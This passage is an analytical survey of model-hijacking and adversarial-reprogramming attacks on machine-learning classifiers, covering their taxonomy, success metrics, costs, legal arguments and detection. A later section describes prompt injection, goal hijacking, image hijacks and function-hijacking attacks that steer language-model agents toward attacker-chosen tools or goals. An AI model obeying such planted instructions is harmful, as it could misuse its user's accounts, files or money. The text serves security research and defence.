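An untrained network identified 67% of the people, while the same design trained to recognise emotions had reached little more than 40% on the same collection. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but the comparison fits the earlier suggestion that training a network to recognise emotions makes it discard differences between faces. A trained network had a large advantage only on the photographs in CIFAR-100, which also fits the idea of borrowed features.

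### Comparing outputs and steering them

For unrelated tasks, Ghorbel and colleagues instead propose that the victim acts as a random projection, which replaces a long list of numbers with a shorter list of randomly weighted sums. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that this can approximately preserve the distances between a set of points. Two images of a 3 that were close together would stay close together as features, and the nearest reference would usually remain the nearest.

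The lemma covers only linear projections, as Ghorbel and colleagues acknowledge. For networks with nonlinear layers, they cite *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2015), which proved that such networks also preserve distances when their weights are random. The paper also claimed that a random network treats points from the same class differently from points in different classes, which would make it a kind of classifier. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) disputes the claim about classes.

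A calculation for one very wide random ReLU layer supports the objection. Two inputs of equal length that are 30° apart come out about 28° apart, and two that are 90° apart come out about 71° apart. The layer shrinks large distances most, so it doesn't move the classes further apart, but it preserves the order of the distances, which is all SnatchML needs.

Reprogramming and SnatchML use a network's scores differently, which explains why SnatchML could easily use random networks when most attackers could not reprogram them. Reprogramming with a label mapping succeeds only if the right label gets the highest score. Suppose a badly scaled network gives "goldfish" a score of 5.00 for every 3 and 5.01 for every 8, and gives every other label less than 2. "Goldfish" always scores highest, so the label mapping returns the same digit every time. SnatchML can still tell the two digits apart because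 it compares the scores with stored references, which doesn't require the highest-scoring label to change.

The same explanation fits the gap between the random network's features and its logits on digits. A projection needs enough outputs to preserve distances well, and an emotion classifier has only a few logits.

### How well raw pixels do

If a random projection is enough, the attacker might do as well by comparing the images directly. Ghorbel and colleagues do not report that comparison, but others have published figures for digits. According to *The MNIST Database*, matching each test digit to its nearest neighbours among the raw training images has an error rate of 5.0%, or 95.0% accuracy. The course notes *k-NN Project 3* report 96.6% with ten neighbours. Both are higher than the 93% that SnatchML achieved through ResNet-18 and well above the 80% it achieved through the random network.

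But the number of references makes a large difference. The standard MNIST training set has 60,000 digits, while Breuel's *Nearest Neighbor Classification* apparently used 1,000 and got 82.8% right. SnatchML's formula calls for one reference per class, but Ghorbel and colleagues do not say how many they used for digits. If they used ten, 93% would be impressive, and the trained network would have contributed to it. If they used thousands, the attacker would have got better results without the victim's network. Running the same matching on raw pixels with the same references would show whether the network helped.

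The pixel results also help explain why reprogramming still worked on shuffled digits. The distance between two images is the sum of the differences at each pixel, and the order of the pixels does not affect that sum. Nearest-neighbour matching would score exactly the same on shuffled digits, so a system can do well on MNIST without recognising shapes.

In reprogramming, neither the added pattern nor the label lookup can distinguish a 3 from an 8, so the network has to, even if its weights are random. Random networks don't do this especially well. The blended programs scored 72 to 91% on the four random networks in the table above, while a linear classifier trained on raw pixels scores 88%.

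## How the attacks are classified

The table classifies the attacks described so far by when the attacker acts, what they need to see, what they change and who they are. This is clearer than using labels such as "training-time" or "black-box", because two attacks can share a label and still have little in common.

| Year | Attack | When the attacker acts | What they need to see | What they change | Who they are |
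|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Image frames, Elsayed and colleagues | After training | Weights | Inputs | Outsider |
| 2018 | Word substitution, Neekhara and colleagues | After training | Weights, or only the top label | Inputs | Outsider |
| 2019 | Overlearning, Song and Shmatikov | After training | Features | Nothing | Anyone who receives the features |
| 2020 | Reprogramming by query, Tsai and colleagues | After training | Scores | Inputs | Customer |
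| 2021 | Text and DNA as pictures, Neekhara and colleagues | After training | Weights | Inputs | Outsider |
| 2021 | Chameleon attacks, Salem and colleagues | Before and after training | Top label | Training data and inputs | Data supplier |
| 2023 | Ditto, Si and colleagues | Before and after training | Output text | Training data | Data supplier |
| 2024 | *Vera Verto*, Zhang and colleagues | Before and after training | Top label | Training data and inputs | Data supplier |
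| 2024 | HijackFL, Li and colleagues | During and after training | Weights of an earlier copy, then scores | Inputs | Participant in shared training |
| 2024 | SnatchML, Ghorbel and colleagues | After training | Logits | Nothing | Outsider |
| 2024 | SnatchML, Ghorbel and colleagues | After training | Features | Nothing | Owner |
| 2024 | *CAMH* | During and after training | The whole training process, then logits | Weights and inputs | Whoever trains the model |
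| 2026 | Osmosis distillation, Shi and colleagues | Before and after training | Top label | The whole distilled training set, and inputs | Data supplier |
| 2026 | BADAAS, Cerreta and Costa | After training | Scores, plus gradients in the published version | Inputs | Outsider |
| 2026 | *ReproMIA* | After training | Internals, for language models | Inputs | Outsider or owner |
| 2026 | MOSHI, Pajola and colleagues | During model selection | Candidate models, or only their designs | Validation data, and so the choice of model | Anyone who can alter the validation data |

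MOSHI is the only attack in the table that works by influencing which model the owner chooses, but it is not hijacking by the definition used here.

Poisoning attacks extend beyond training time, because the attacker has to come back later to collect the answers, usually with disguised inputs. In the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) state that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs. The Chameleon attacks also require both, but Ditto does not, because its attacker submits ordinary reviews.

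HijackFL is the hardest attack to classify. Li and colleagues call model hijacking a new class of training-time attack, but their attacker alters only the final queries.

What the attacker changes matters more in practice than when they act. Ghorbel and colleagues and Li and colleagues both point out that an attacker who leaves the model unchanged cannot lower its accuracy on the original task, and can use the same model for several hijacking tasks at once. A poisoner needs new poison for every task and may damage the model. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, a malicious participant scaled up a poisoned update so that averaging it with other participants' updates would not cancel it out, and the shared model's accuracy on 100 kinds of object fell from 54.6% to 31.0%.

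The table doesn't use "white-box" and "black-box" because researchers define these terms differently. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a list from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, counts an attack as white-box if the attacker knows the learning algorithm or has the source code. Vassilev and colleagues are stricter, and classify an attacker as grey-box if they have the model and its weights but not the training data. By that definition, the 2018 attack on image classifiers needs only grey-box access.

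Some researchers also use "repurposing" for an attack that does not belong in the table. In *UniReFP* (2026), the attacker takes a protected vision model, replaces its output module with one for another task, and may set 70% of the weights in the rest of the network to zero. This is theft followed by transfer learning, and the thief runs the altered copy. The owner loses control of a product but does not supply the computing power, and the results do not appear under the owner's name.

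### Did hijacking move from training to inference?

According to a common account, hijacking began as a training-time attack and later moved to inference. Ghorbel and colleagues write that earlier work treats it as a training-time attack, and they present SnatchML as a departure from that. Shi and colleagues still introduced hijacking as a training-time strategy in 2026.

This account fits the dates only if reprogramming is not counted as hijacking. The 2018 reprogramming attack already worked on trained networks, the Chameleon attacks of 2021 took place during training, and SnatchML, in 2024, again worked on trained networks.

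Salem and colleagues distinguish model hijacking from adversarial reprogramming. They describe reprogramming as a similar attack that happens at test time and assumes knowledge of the victim model, whereas their own attack assumes none. But a 2018 attack had already reprogrammed text classifiers without that knowledge, using only the labels they output.

Timing is the only remaining criterion that could separate hijacking from reprogramming. But defining hijacking as a training-time attack also excludes SnatchML, an "inference-time hijacking attack". Dropping that condition to include SnatchML would also include the 2018 reprogramming attack.

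The same problem also affects Ghorbel and colleagues' claim that all previous approaches limit the hijacking task to the number of classes in the original task. The Chameleon attacks do have this limit, but Neekhara and colleagues had already overcome it in 2021.

SnatchML added an attack that needs no pattern fitted to the victim model and no change to the input. Song and Shmatikov's 2019 attack also left the input unchanged, but the attacker had to train a second network.

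Researchers have continued to develop both approaches, publishing new reprogramming attacks in 2020, 2021 and 2026, and new poisoning attacks in 2023, 2024 and 2026. The attacks have not steadily become easier to carry out, because although reprogramming came to need less access, some later poisoning attacks need more control than the first one did.

### Is a backdoor a special case of hijacking?

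Salem and colleagues count a backdoor attack as a form of model hijacking in which the attacker's task is to give every triggered input the same label. This claim can be checked against their own four requirements for model hijacking.

A classifier with ten equally common classes could have a backdoor that makes it answer "cat" whenever a white square appears in the corner of a picture. This backdoor meets all four requirements. The model still does well on ordinary pictures. The poisoned pictures look like the owner's, apart from the square. The model answers "cat" when the square is present. Without the square, it answers "cat" only for pictures of cats, about one in ten, which is no better than guessing at a task where "cat" is always right.

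The special-case claim is formally correct, but it leaves out what the attacker gains. A backdoor's owner already knows that the answer will be "cat", so the model computes nothing for them, and the backdoor is no use for parasitic computing. They gain only if somebody else acts on the wrong answer, as when a face-recognition system opens a door. A hijacker reads the answer themselves and does not need anyone else to rely on it. Li and colleagues accept the special-case view only "to some extent", and add that hijacking is harder because it involves an entirely different task.

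One could also describe the Chameleon attack as a set of ten backdoors, in which the marks that go with a handwritten 3 trigger the label "cat", the marks that go with a 2 trigger "bird", and so on. But someone using ten ordinary triggers chooses which one to add, and so knows which label the model will return. In the Chameleon attack, the Camouflager adds the marks without being given the digit's label, and the attacker learns the digit from the model's output. It is better to classify attacks by whether the attacker learns something new from the output than by whether they use a trigger. This criterion also works for Ditto, which has no trigger.

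### Do camouflaged images share nothing?

Salem and colleagues also claim that their attack has an advantage over reprogramming. They argue that an owner who learns the adversarial program can easily patch the model, because every image uses the same program. Learning about one camouflaged image would not help against the others, because they have no common feature.

An adversarial program is easier to spot than camouflage. In its simplest form, it is a fixed frame that anyone who compares two of the attacker's images will see. Two camouflaged images can show different photographs and have different marks.

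The victim model can classify new camouflaged images only because it has learned features that the images of each digit share, and those features come from the Camouflager. The attacker uses the same Camouflager for the poisoning data and for every later query, so it is a shared transformation, like an adversarial program. An adversarial program adds the same values to every image, whereas the Camouflager computes its changes from the two images it combines.

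An owner who obtained the Camouflager, or enough of its images, could probably train a detector to find the rest. The owner's training set already contains thousands of these images, but the owner still has to work out which they are.

Reprogramming may even be harder to patch than poisoning. If the owner blocks one frame, an attacker with the weights can compute another. The owner of a poisoned model can remove the poisoned data and retrain, after which the model can no longer perform the hijacking task. This fix doesn't work against reprogramming, which involves no poisoned data.

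### Official lists

Microsoft's list, by Siva Kumar and colleagues, includes 11 kinds of deliberate attack. Reprogramming is the sixth, listed separately from both poisoning and backdoors. Their example is the network that Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed to count squares.

They classify reprogramming as an attack on integrity and availability, but it fits neither of their definitions well. They define integrity as the assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system, and reprogramming does not modify it. Availability means that authorised parties can reach the system, and a reprogrammer would threaten that only by sending enough queries to crowd out other users.

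The list also records whether each attack breaks traditional rules of access. Reprogramming and poisoning do not, while a backdoor planted by a malicious provider does. The list dates from November 2019, before the Chameleon attacks. Hijacking would fall under two of its entries, depending on who the attacker is. The Chameleon attacks would count as poisoning without a breach of access, while *CAMH* would be closer to the malicious provider.

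The NIST taxonomy is harder to apply. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their index of attacks has no entry for reprogramming or model hijacking. (NIST announced in June 2025 that the index's first page contains an error, which a future version may correct.) They may have left these attacks out only because they aimed to cover the most widely studied and currently effective attacks rather than the whole literature.

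Even so, it is difficult to say where some of these attacks would go:

- The Chameleon attacks fit best under backdoor poisoning, since the attacker plants marks in the training data and uses them again in queries.
- Reprogramming half fits the definition of an integrity violation, in which an attacker makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce the predictions the attacker wants. The predictions are what the attacker wants, but it is unclear what misperforming would mean, since ImageNet has no correct label for a handwritten digit.
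- SnatchML does not fit that definition at all, because the emotion model goes on reporting emotions as it should. It is closer to a privacy attack, but the privacy attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe for classifiers reveal things about the training data or the model. SnatchML reveals who is in a new photograph.

Vassilev and colleagues have a category called misuse, but only for generative AI, and they define it as getting around technical restrictions the owner has placed on the system. An animal classifier that accepts any image has no such restriction. The categories for classifiers suit attacks that damage a system or extract secrets from it, and parasitic computing may do neither.

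### Models built to follow instructions

Hijacking is harder to define for a general-purpose language model, which may have no original task to depart from.

A company that builds a product on a general-purpose language model usually gives it a task through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. An example from Vassilev and colleagues begins "You are a helpful financial assistant". The original task then belongs to the application rather than the model.

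In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that overrides the instructions a model was given. This is possible because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel and may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. The attacker can be the user, or can plant the text in a web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce something its safety restrictions should prevent.

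*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection and jailbreaks together as "instruction hijacking". It classifies attacks on language models by questions much like the four above, and also by whether the effect persists. Instruction hijacking affects one session, while poisoned data has a lasting effect on the model.

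The distinction is useful for classifiers too. An adversarial program leaves the model unchanged, so it counts as transient, although the attacker can keep using the program until the owner changes the model. Villa and colleagues' list of possible attackers fits classifiers less well, because it includes a user, a third party or someone in the supply chain, but not an owner who misuses the model, as in SnatchML.

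Classifying these attacks by the usual security goals works no better than it did for attacks on classifiers. Villa and colleagues describe instruction hijacking as a violation of integrity, but their comparison of attacks lists prompt injection under confidentiality.

Several attacks on language models have "hijacking" in their names, but most resemble backdoors more than hijacking as defined here. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro used the term "goal hijacking" for injected text that makes an application print a phrase chosen by the attacker instead of doing its intended task. The attacker already knows the phrase, so the model doesn't compute an answer for them.

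The "image hijacks" that Bailey and colleagues described in 2023 are closer in method to the 2018 attack. The attacker uses gradients from a fixed model to adjust a picture so that it controls the behavior of a model that reads both images and text. Some of these pictures make the model print a fixed text. Others make it copy what the user wrote, so the output depends on text the attacker did not know.

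Function hijacking targets agents, which are language models that act through software tools. The model reads a list of tool descriptions and picks a tool to suit the user's request. *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker controls one tool's description and adds text to make the model choose that tool whatever the user asks for. The attacker optimises the text in advance on a set of requests. The text worked on 62.5% to 81.9% of new requests, depending on the model, but on only 11.2% to 27.6% when tried on models it was not optimised for.

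This is much like an adversarial program, since the attacker leaves the model unchanged and computes one pattern to use for every request, and the pattern transfers poorly. But the pattern always directs the model toward the same tool. Belkhiter and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean how often the model picks that tool, whereas in the hijacking literature the term means accuracy on a second task.

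Some attacks on agents also leave the original task intact to avoid notice. In *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a browser agent carries out the attacker's goal partway through the user's task and then finishes that task.

Attacks on language models mostly do not need the translation between tasks, because a language model takes its instructions and gives its answers in words. Their success is also less surprising than an animal classifier counting squares, because a language model that follows a planted instruction is doing what it was trained to do, though for the wrong person.

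The attacks also have different victims. If someone hijacks an image classifier, its other users will probably never notice. But a planted instruction that takes over an agent can make it act with its user's accounts and files, so the user can lose data or money. The danger comes from the agent's permissions, and the attacker may have no interest in the computation itself.

The closest match to hijacking in the original sense is getting a chatbot to do a different task from the one it was given. Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to discuss only the shop's products, and a visitor gets it to write computer code at the shop's expense. Vassilev and colleagues would class this as misuse, because they count a system prompt as a technical restriction.

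## How success is measured and whether the claimed harms follow

Papers on hijacking usually report two numbers. Utility is the victim model's accuracy on its original task, and attack success rate is its accuracy on the hijacking task:

utility = original-task test images classified correctly ÷ all original-task test images

attack success rate = hijacking-task test images classified correctly ÷ all hijacking-task test images

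For the attack success rate, the attacker first disguises or transforms the test images, as in a real attack.

Utility and attack success rate are hard to interpret without a baseline. A utility of 68% is a heavy loss if a clean model scores 88% but no loss if a clean model also scores 68%, so Salem and colleagues judge utility by how close the hijacked model comes to a clean one. An attack success rate of 50% is no better than guessing on a task with two equally common classes, but far better than guessing on one with a hundred.

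### Ratios, bounds and shortlists

*CAMH* builds the comparison into the measures themselves:

Camouflage Ratio = hijacked model's accuracy on the original task ÷ clean model's accuracy on the original task

Exploitability Ratio = hijacked model's accuracy on the hijacking task ÷ accuracy of a model trained only for the hijacking task

For example, one hijacked ResNet34 had 90.82% accuracy on its original task, classifying traffic signs, and 91.82% on the hijacking task, classifying house numbers. Models trained only for one of these tasks had 91.35% accuracy on traffic signs and 95.64% on house numbers. The Camouflage Ratio is therefore 99.4% and the Exploitability Ratio 96.0%.

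These ratios can stay high even when the number of errors rises sharply. A clean ResNet18 classifies 99.22% of handwritten digits correctly, so a Camouflage Ratio of 98% means its error rate rises from 0.8% to 2.8%, or about three and a half times as many mistakes. On CIFAR-100, where the clean model is only 61.57% accurate, the same ratio means about 3% more mistakes, so the owner of the digit classifier is much more likely to notice the change.

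The Exploitability Ratio also overstates an attack's success if the dedicated model is weak. The dedicated CIFAR-10 model in *CAMH* scored 88.2%, so an attack with 80% accuracy would get a ratio of 91%. The ratio would be 84% if the attack were compared with networks that score 95% on CIFAR-10.

Ghorbel and colleagues instead report accuracy between two reference points. The lower bound is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 1/m for m equally common classes. The upper bound, which is a practical reference and not a mathematical limit, is the accuracy of a model they trained on both tasks without trying to hide the second.

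Papers also use top-k accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the k best matches. With m classes, this raises chance from 1/m to k/m. One heartbeat classifier matched 29.7% of recordings to the right person out of 90, and the right person was among the top five for 54.2%. The top-five accuracy is higher but only about 10 times chance, compared with about 27 times for the top-one accuracy.

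A shortlist is useful for surveillance because a person can check five candidates by eye. Ghorbel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a woman where four of the five candidates are men, so the attacker can guess that the fifth is the right one. The attacker does that last step by looking at the photographs, so the victim model is only partly responsible for the identification. A list of five possible digits is almost useless to someone who wants digits read automatically.

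### The same result by four measures

SnatchML used an emotion model to identify people from a set of 85 with about 40% accuracy at best, compared with an upper bound of up to 98%. It also used the features of an age model, a ResNet-9, to infer gender with 61.8% accuracy, compared with an upper bound of 88.1%. Which result is better depends on the measure.

| Measure | Identifying 85 people | Inferring gender |
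|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 61.8% |
| Multiple of chance | 34 | 1.2 |
| Share of the upper bound | 41% | 70% |
| Share of the distance from chance to the upper bound | 40% | 31% |

Gender scores highest on accuracy and on the share of the upper bound, which works like the Exploitability Ratio. But guessing by coin toss would already reach 57% of the upper bound for gender. The multiple of chance has the opposite bias, since it can't exceed 2 on a task with two equally common classes.

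The last row is the fairest measure because guessing scores 0% and open training scores 100%. Ghorbel and colleagues give both bounds but do not calculate this figure. Even this measure does not show whether a result is useful. Identification that is wrong three times in five would be far too unreliable for a door lock, but it might be good enough to pick out people for follow-up.

### Why the studies cannot be ranked

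The studies rarely use the same pair of tasks, but published results exist for several attacks that hijack a CIFAR-10 classifier to recognize MNIST digits. All accuracies are percentages.

| Attack | What the attacker could do | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Salem and colleagues | Add 40,000 labelled images to the training data | 99.0 | 89.2 |
| Osmosis distillation, Shi and colleagues | Supply the whole training set | 98.8 | 67.8 |
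| HijackFL, Li and colleagues | Take part in training and copy the model | 92.8 (nine digits only) | Unaffected |
| SnatchML on ResNet-50, Ghorbel and colleagues | Read the model's features | 91 | Unaffected |
| SnatchML on ResNet-50, Ghorbel and colleagues | Read the model's logits | 62 | Unaffected |

The attacks that score highest on digits also assume the attacker has the most influence over the training data, so the table doesn't show whether Chameleon is a better method than SnatchML. An attacker who can only read logits cannot use Chameleon, because it requires influence over the training data.

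MNIST is also too easy to separate good attacks from mediocre ones, since matching raw pixels alone classifies about 95% of the digits correctly. Differences show up on harder tasks. In the experiments by Salem and colleagues, camouflage reduced accuracy by half a point when they hid digits in CIFAR-10 but by 6.3 points when they hid faces.

Researchers sometimes rerun older attacks for comparison, but the results are not always informative. In the *CAMH* rerun of the Chameleon attacks, for example, accuracy on house numbers hidden in a digit reader was below 9.6%, slightly worse than random guessing. The attacks may be unable to handle this pair, or the reimplementation, which used 20,000 disguised images instead of 40,000, may have gone wrong. A failure this complete is poor evidence of how much better the new attack is. The comparison by Shi and colleagues has a different problem, because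 it gave the older attacks half the training data.

Results can be hard to compare even within one paper. Salem and colleagues report 89.2% utility for CIFAR-10 in their main digit experiment but 95.2% when they changed the feature extractor used to train the Camouflager. The new extractor is unlikely to have improved the victim model's performance on its original task by six points. The victim model probably started from pretrained weights, as it did in the preceding test. If so, those weights may also have contributed to the fall in attack success from 99% to 80.7%.

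Small test sets make reported accuracies uncertain. Tsai and colleagues tested their reprogrammed commercial services on brain scans from 104 people. With so few people, an accuracy of 67% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The services scored 65.7% to 67.8% on this task, so the differences between them are too small to show that any one performed better.

### Measuring stealth

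Salem and colleagues measured how closely the poisoned images resemble the owner's by taking 1,000 images of each kind, finding the closest original image to each camouflaged one, and averaging the Euclidean distances. They did the same for undisguised digits. With CIFAR-10 as the original task, the average distance was 0.51 for camouflaged digits and 0.93 for undisguised ones. They describe the camouflaged figure as about 82% lower.

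The fall is actually 45%:

(0.93 − 0.51) ÷ 0.93 = 0.45

The 82% figure evidently comes from dividing by 0.51, so it means that the plain digits were 82% farther away than the camouflaged ones. The figure for CelebA has the same error. The distance there fell from 1.2 to 0.77, which is a drop of 36%, not 56%.

A bigger puzzle is the scale of the distances, which the paper does not give. It cannot be based on colour values from 0 to 1. The images have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, so on that scale a total distance of 0.51 would mean a typical change of 0.0013 per value, or about a third of one of the usual 256 brightness steps. That change would be invisible, but the camouflaged images have visible artefacts. A plain white digit also could not be within 0.93 of a photograph on that scale.

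There is also no figure for the distance between an ordinary CIFAR-10 image and its nearest neighbour, so nobody can judge whether 0.51 is close. That distance could even be too small, because an image much nearer to an original than any two originals are to each other would stand out in a search for near-duplicates.

Euclidean distance is also a poor guide to what people notice. By this measure, brightening a whole picture of this size by 5% of the range from black to white changes it about as much as turning an 11-pixel-wide black square white. Few people would notice the brightening, but the square would stand out.

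The other common evidence is a t-SNE plot. t-SNE converts the distances between images into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges dots on a flat plot so that they have similar neighbours. Salem and colleagues plotted 100 images of each kind and found the camouflaged ones mixed in with the originals. Shi and colleagues plotted the victim model's features and saw the same mixing, which they say "proves" that the two kinds of sample are indistinguishable at the feature level.

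A t-SNE plot cannot prove this. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that the plot does not reliably reveal how strongly groups differ. If squared distances are 1 within a group and 9 between groups, adding 1,000 to all of them gives 1,001 and 1,009. Points are then almost as far from their own group as from other groups, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots. Bergam and colleagues also found that points far from all the others often end up inside the main cluster. Poisoned images could be such outliers, and the plot might hide them. Bergam and colleagues did not examine the hijacking plots, which may be accurate, but mixed dots are weak evidence of stealth.

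Machines can evidently detect the marks, since the victim model learns to use them. A better test of stealth would be to give people or a filter a mixture of clean and camouflaged images and count the hits and false alarms. The result would have to apply to the whole dataset, because an owner who finds one suspicious image can look for more. Suppose a reviewer notices only one in 20 of the camouflaged images they see. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, 44% of the training images were camouflaged, so a reviewer who looked at 100 random images would still have about an 89% chance of noticing at least one.

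### Is hijacking cheaper than running a model?

The argument about parasitic computing depends on three premises:

1. The victim's answers cost the attacker less than answers from a model of their own.
2. Preparing each query takes less computation than doing the task directly.
3. The savings are larger than the cost of building the attack.

For the cost of a model, Salem and colleagues cite Google's hosting prices in Europe, which were $0.11 to $2.44 an hour. Prices were still in this range in September 2026, when Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing* listed $1.375 an hour for hosting an image classifier. That is about $1,000 a month for a model that runs all the time. The charge continues until the customer takes the model down, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI pricing*, an earlier version of the list.

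This price is for a managed service, which an attacker doesn't need. Holori's *e2-standard-2*, a third-party price list from January 2026, gives $0.067 an hour, or about $49 a month, for a small Google server with two virtual processors. ResNet-18, a typical victim in these experiments, requires about 1.8 billion multiplications per picture, so a server like this should process several pictures a second.

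An attacker who pays a service's normal price per query loses money. At Clarifai's 2020 price of about a tenth of a cent per query, 49,000 queries cost $49. The small server classifies five pictures a second, so it could do the same work in under three hours for about 18 cents. Salem and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a public model with free access, but a limit on the number of free queries would limit what the attacker can save.

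The attacker's work per query depends on the attack. An adversarial program needs only an addition and a table lookup, so the second premise holds. The premise is doubtful for the Chameleon attacks, because the attacker has to run the Camouflager on every image. If each of its layers halves or doubles the image's width, as is usual in such networks, the Camouflager needs about 290 million multiplications per image. That is about a sixth of what ResNet-18 needs, so the attacker gets more computation than they put in. But a small network designed for handwritten digits needs less than half a million multiplications, so disguising a digit would take several hundred times as much computation as classifying it directly.

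Building the attack also costs money. Tsai and colleagues paid between $20.46 and $31.68 for their best result on each pair of service and task, while renting the small server for two weeks would cost $23. Spending less gave worse results. On the Microsoft service, accuracy on the autism task was 62.3% with $11.16 of spending and 48.2%, no better than guessing, with $3.72. Salem and colleagues list the cost of training the Camouflager as a limitation of their attack, although the attacker can reuse it on several victims. In *CAMH*'s scenario, the attacker trains the whole victim model and could keep a copy.

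For image classifiers of the size used in these experiments, parasitic computing is not worthwhile unless the queries are free and the attacker has some reason not to run a small model. It makes more sense when the victim model is expensive to run and the task needs no elaborate translation. Getting a shop's chatbot to write code is an example, but it is very different from the attacks that the hijacking papers tested.

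### Would anyone blame the owner?

The accountability argument depends on someone discovering the forbidden service, tracing it to the owner's model, and then holding the owner responsible instead of the attacker.

If the attacker offers the service to the public, someone could plausibly discover it, but tracing it to the hijacked model is harder. Suppose the attacker runs a website that recognises faces in pornographic films, and its server secretly sends camouflaged images to a company's animal classifier. Visitors see only the website, while the company's records contain odd pictures of ships that its model labelled "cat". To connect the two, an investigator would need the Camouflager and the label mapping, but both are on the attacker's computer, so an investigator who has them has probably already found the attacker.

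An attacker who wants to frame the company that owns the model could publish these tools and name the company. Anyone could then check that its model performs the forbidden task. This would be most damaging after a poisoning attack, because the model would have learned the task from data the company holds. A company accused on the basis of SnatchML would have a better defence, because the same method works with many other networks, including some with random weights.

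The stealth of the Chameleon attacks makes it harder to frame a model's owner. The attacks work only on disguised images, so an investigator who tested the model with ordinary photographs of faces would find no evidence of the hidden task, and the owner could cite that result as a defense.

Salem and colleagues, *CAMH*, and Shi and colleagues all warn that owners could face accusations or legal trouble, but none cites a law or court case that would make an owner liable for a task someone else hid in a model. In *CAMH*'s outsourcing scenario, the owner would also have an obvious suspect, the contractor who trained the model. Damage to the owner's reputation is more plausible than legal liability, because a newspaper can run a story with less proof than a court would require. But an attacker who only wants a scandal could upload illegal pictures to the owner's server without hijacking a model.

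These three papers and the one by Ghorbel and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of harm and describe no case outside the laboratory. Tsai and colleagues came closest to a real attack in this literature when they reprogrammed Clarifai's commercial service, but they did so as paying customers and harmed nobody.

Hijacking may have happened despite the lack of examples, because someone who used SnatchML on a public service would look like any other customer and the owner might never find out. Framing works only if people hear about it, so a successful case should leave public evidence, such as an accusation against a named company. Anyone who claims that this harm is already occurring should be able to point to such a case.

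### Rules based on a model's purpose

When the attacker owns the model, there is no separate owner to frame. For example, a company might secretly use a vendor's emotion-recognition model to identify people on camera. Ghorbel and colleagues argue that this case reveals a gap in risk-based regulation such as the EU AI Act. They say the Act rates a system's risk by the task its model was trained for, which assumes that a model trained for one task is unlikely to learn another. SnatchML is evidence against that assumption.

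They are right that training for a harmless task doesn't guarantee a harmless model, but their description of the EU AI Act is too narrow. They cite a web page consulted in November 2023, before the EU adopted the final text in 2024. That text relies heavily on "intended purpose", which it defines as the use that the provider intends, according to its instructions, sales material and technical documents. But it also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use a system. Under Article 25, a deployer who changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider.

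This seems to cover the scenario. The Act treats remote biometric identification as high-risk where it is not banned. It describes the practice as identifying people, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, which is what SnatchML does on a security camera. The buyer would be responsible for the new use, and the vendor's paperwork for emotion recognition would not cover it.

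The Act also classes emotion recognition as a high-risk use, and bans it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Once researchers have published a way to identify people through emotion models, a vendor would find it hard to call that misuse unforeseeable. An ordinary object classifier would be a better example for Ghorbel and colleagues, because it usually falls outside the high-risk category and, in their tests, identified faces more accurately than the emotion models did.

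Enforcement is the more serious problem, because an inspector who checks only the vendor's model and documents will find nothing wrong. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so it might not apply to some of the authorities that Ghorbel and colleagues have in mind.

Hijacking adds less to this danger than it might seem, though. A company that already has the camera footage could get much better results from an ordinary face-recognition program. SnatchML would only help it hide the face recognition, because an inspector who asked which models the company runs would see only the approved one.

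## Detecting and preventing hijacking

A model's owner can look for hijacking in customers' queries, the training data, what the model has learned and the answers it returns. No single check covers every attack. For example, the owner of a cloud classifier sees every reprogrammed image sent to it, but a vendor sees no queries when a customer runs SnatchML on the customer's own cameras.

### Queries

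The standard protection against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the owner trains the network to label altered pictures correctly. It gives almost no protection against reprogramming. Elsayed and colleagues computed a frame that made an Inception V3 network trained this way classify digits. The network classified 97.52% of the test digits correctly, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary version.

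Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to the kind of image it was built for, which leave the correct label unchanged. A strongly coloured border around a handwritten digit is a large change, and ImageNet has no correct label for the result, so the network never learned to resist it. Elsayed and colleagues also point out that the attacker isn't trying to cause a particular mistake. However, the adversarial program they used was a full-strength border. A faint program is closer to what adversarial training prepares a network for, and might work less well.

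An owner can learn more by comparing queries with each other, because an attacker without the weights has to estimate gradients by submitting many slightly different versions of the same image. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) looked for these runs of similar queries with a stateful detector, which remembers what each account has sent. Other researchers had built the detector to catch adversarial examples.

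A small network, the similarity encoder, reduces each query to 256 numbers. It learns from pairs of ImageNet images to place those of the same class close together and those of different classes far apart. The detector stores these numbers, and once an account has sent 50 queries, it computes the average distance from each new query to the 50 nearest stored ones. If the average is below a threshold, the owner blocks the account. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet images arriving in random order.

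In a simulation, an attacker opened a new account each time the previous one was blocked. The attacker reprogrammed ImageNet classifiers to recognise skin lesions and diabetic eye disease, either by computing a program from scratch or by first computing one on a different network and then adjusting it with a few queries to the victim classifier.

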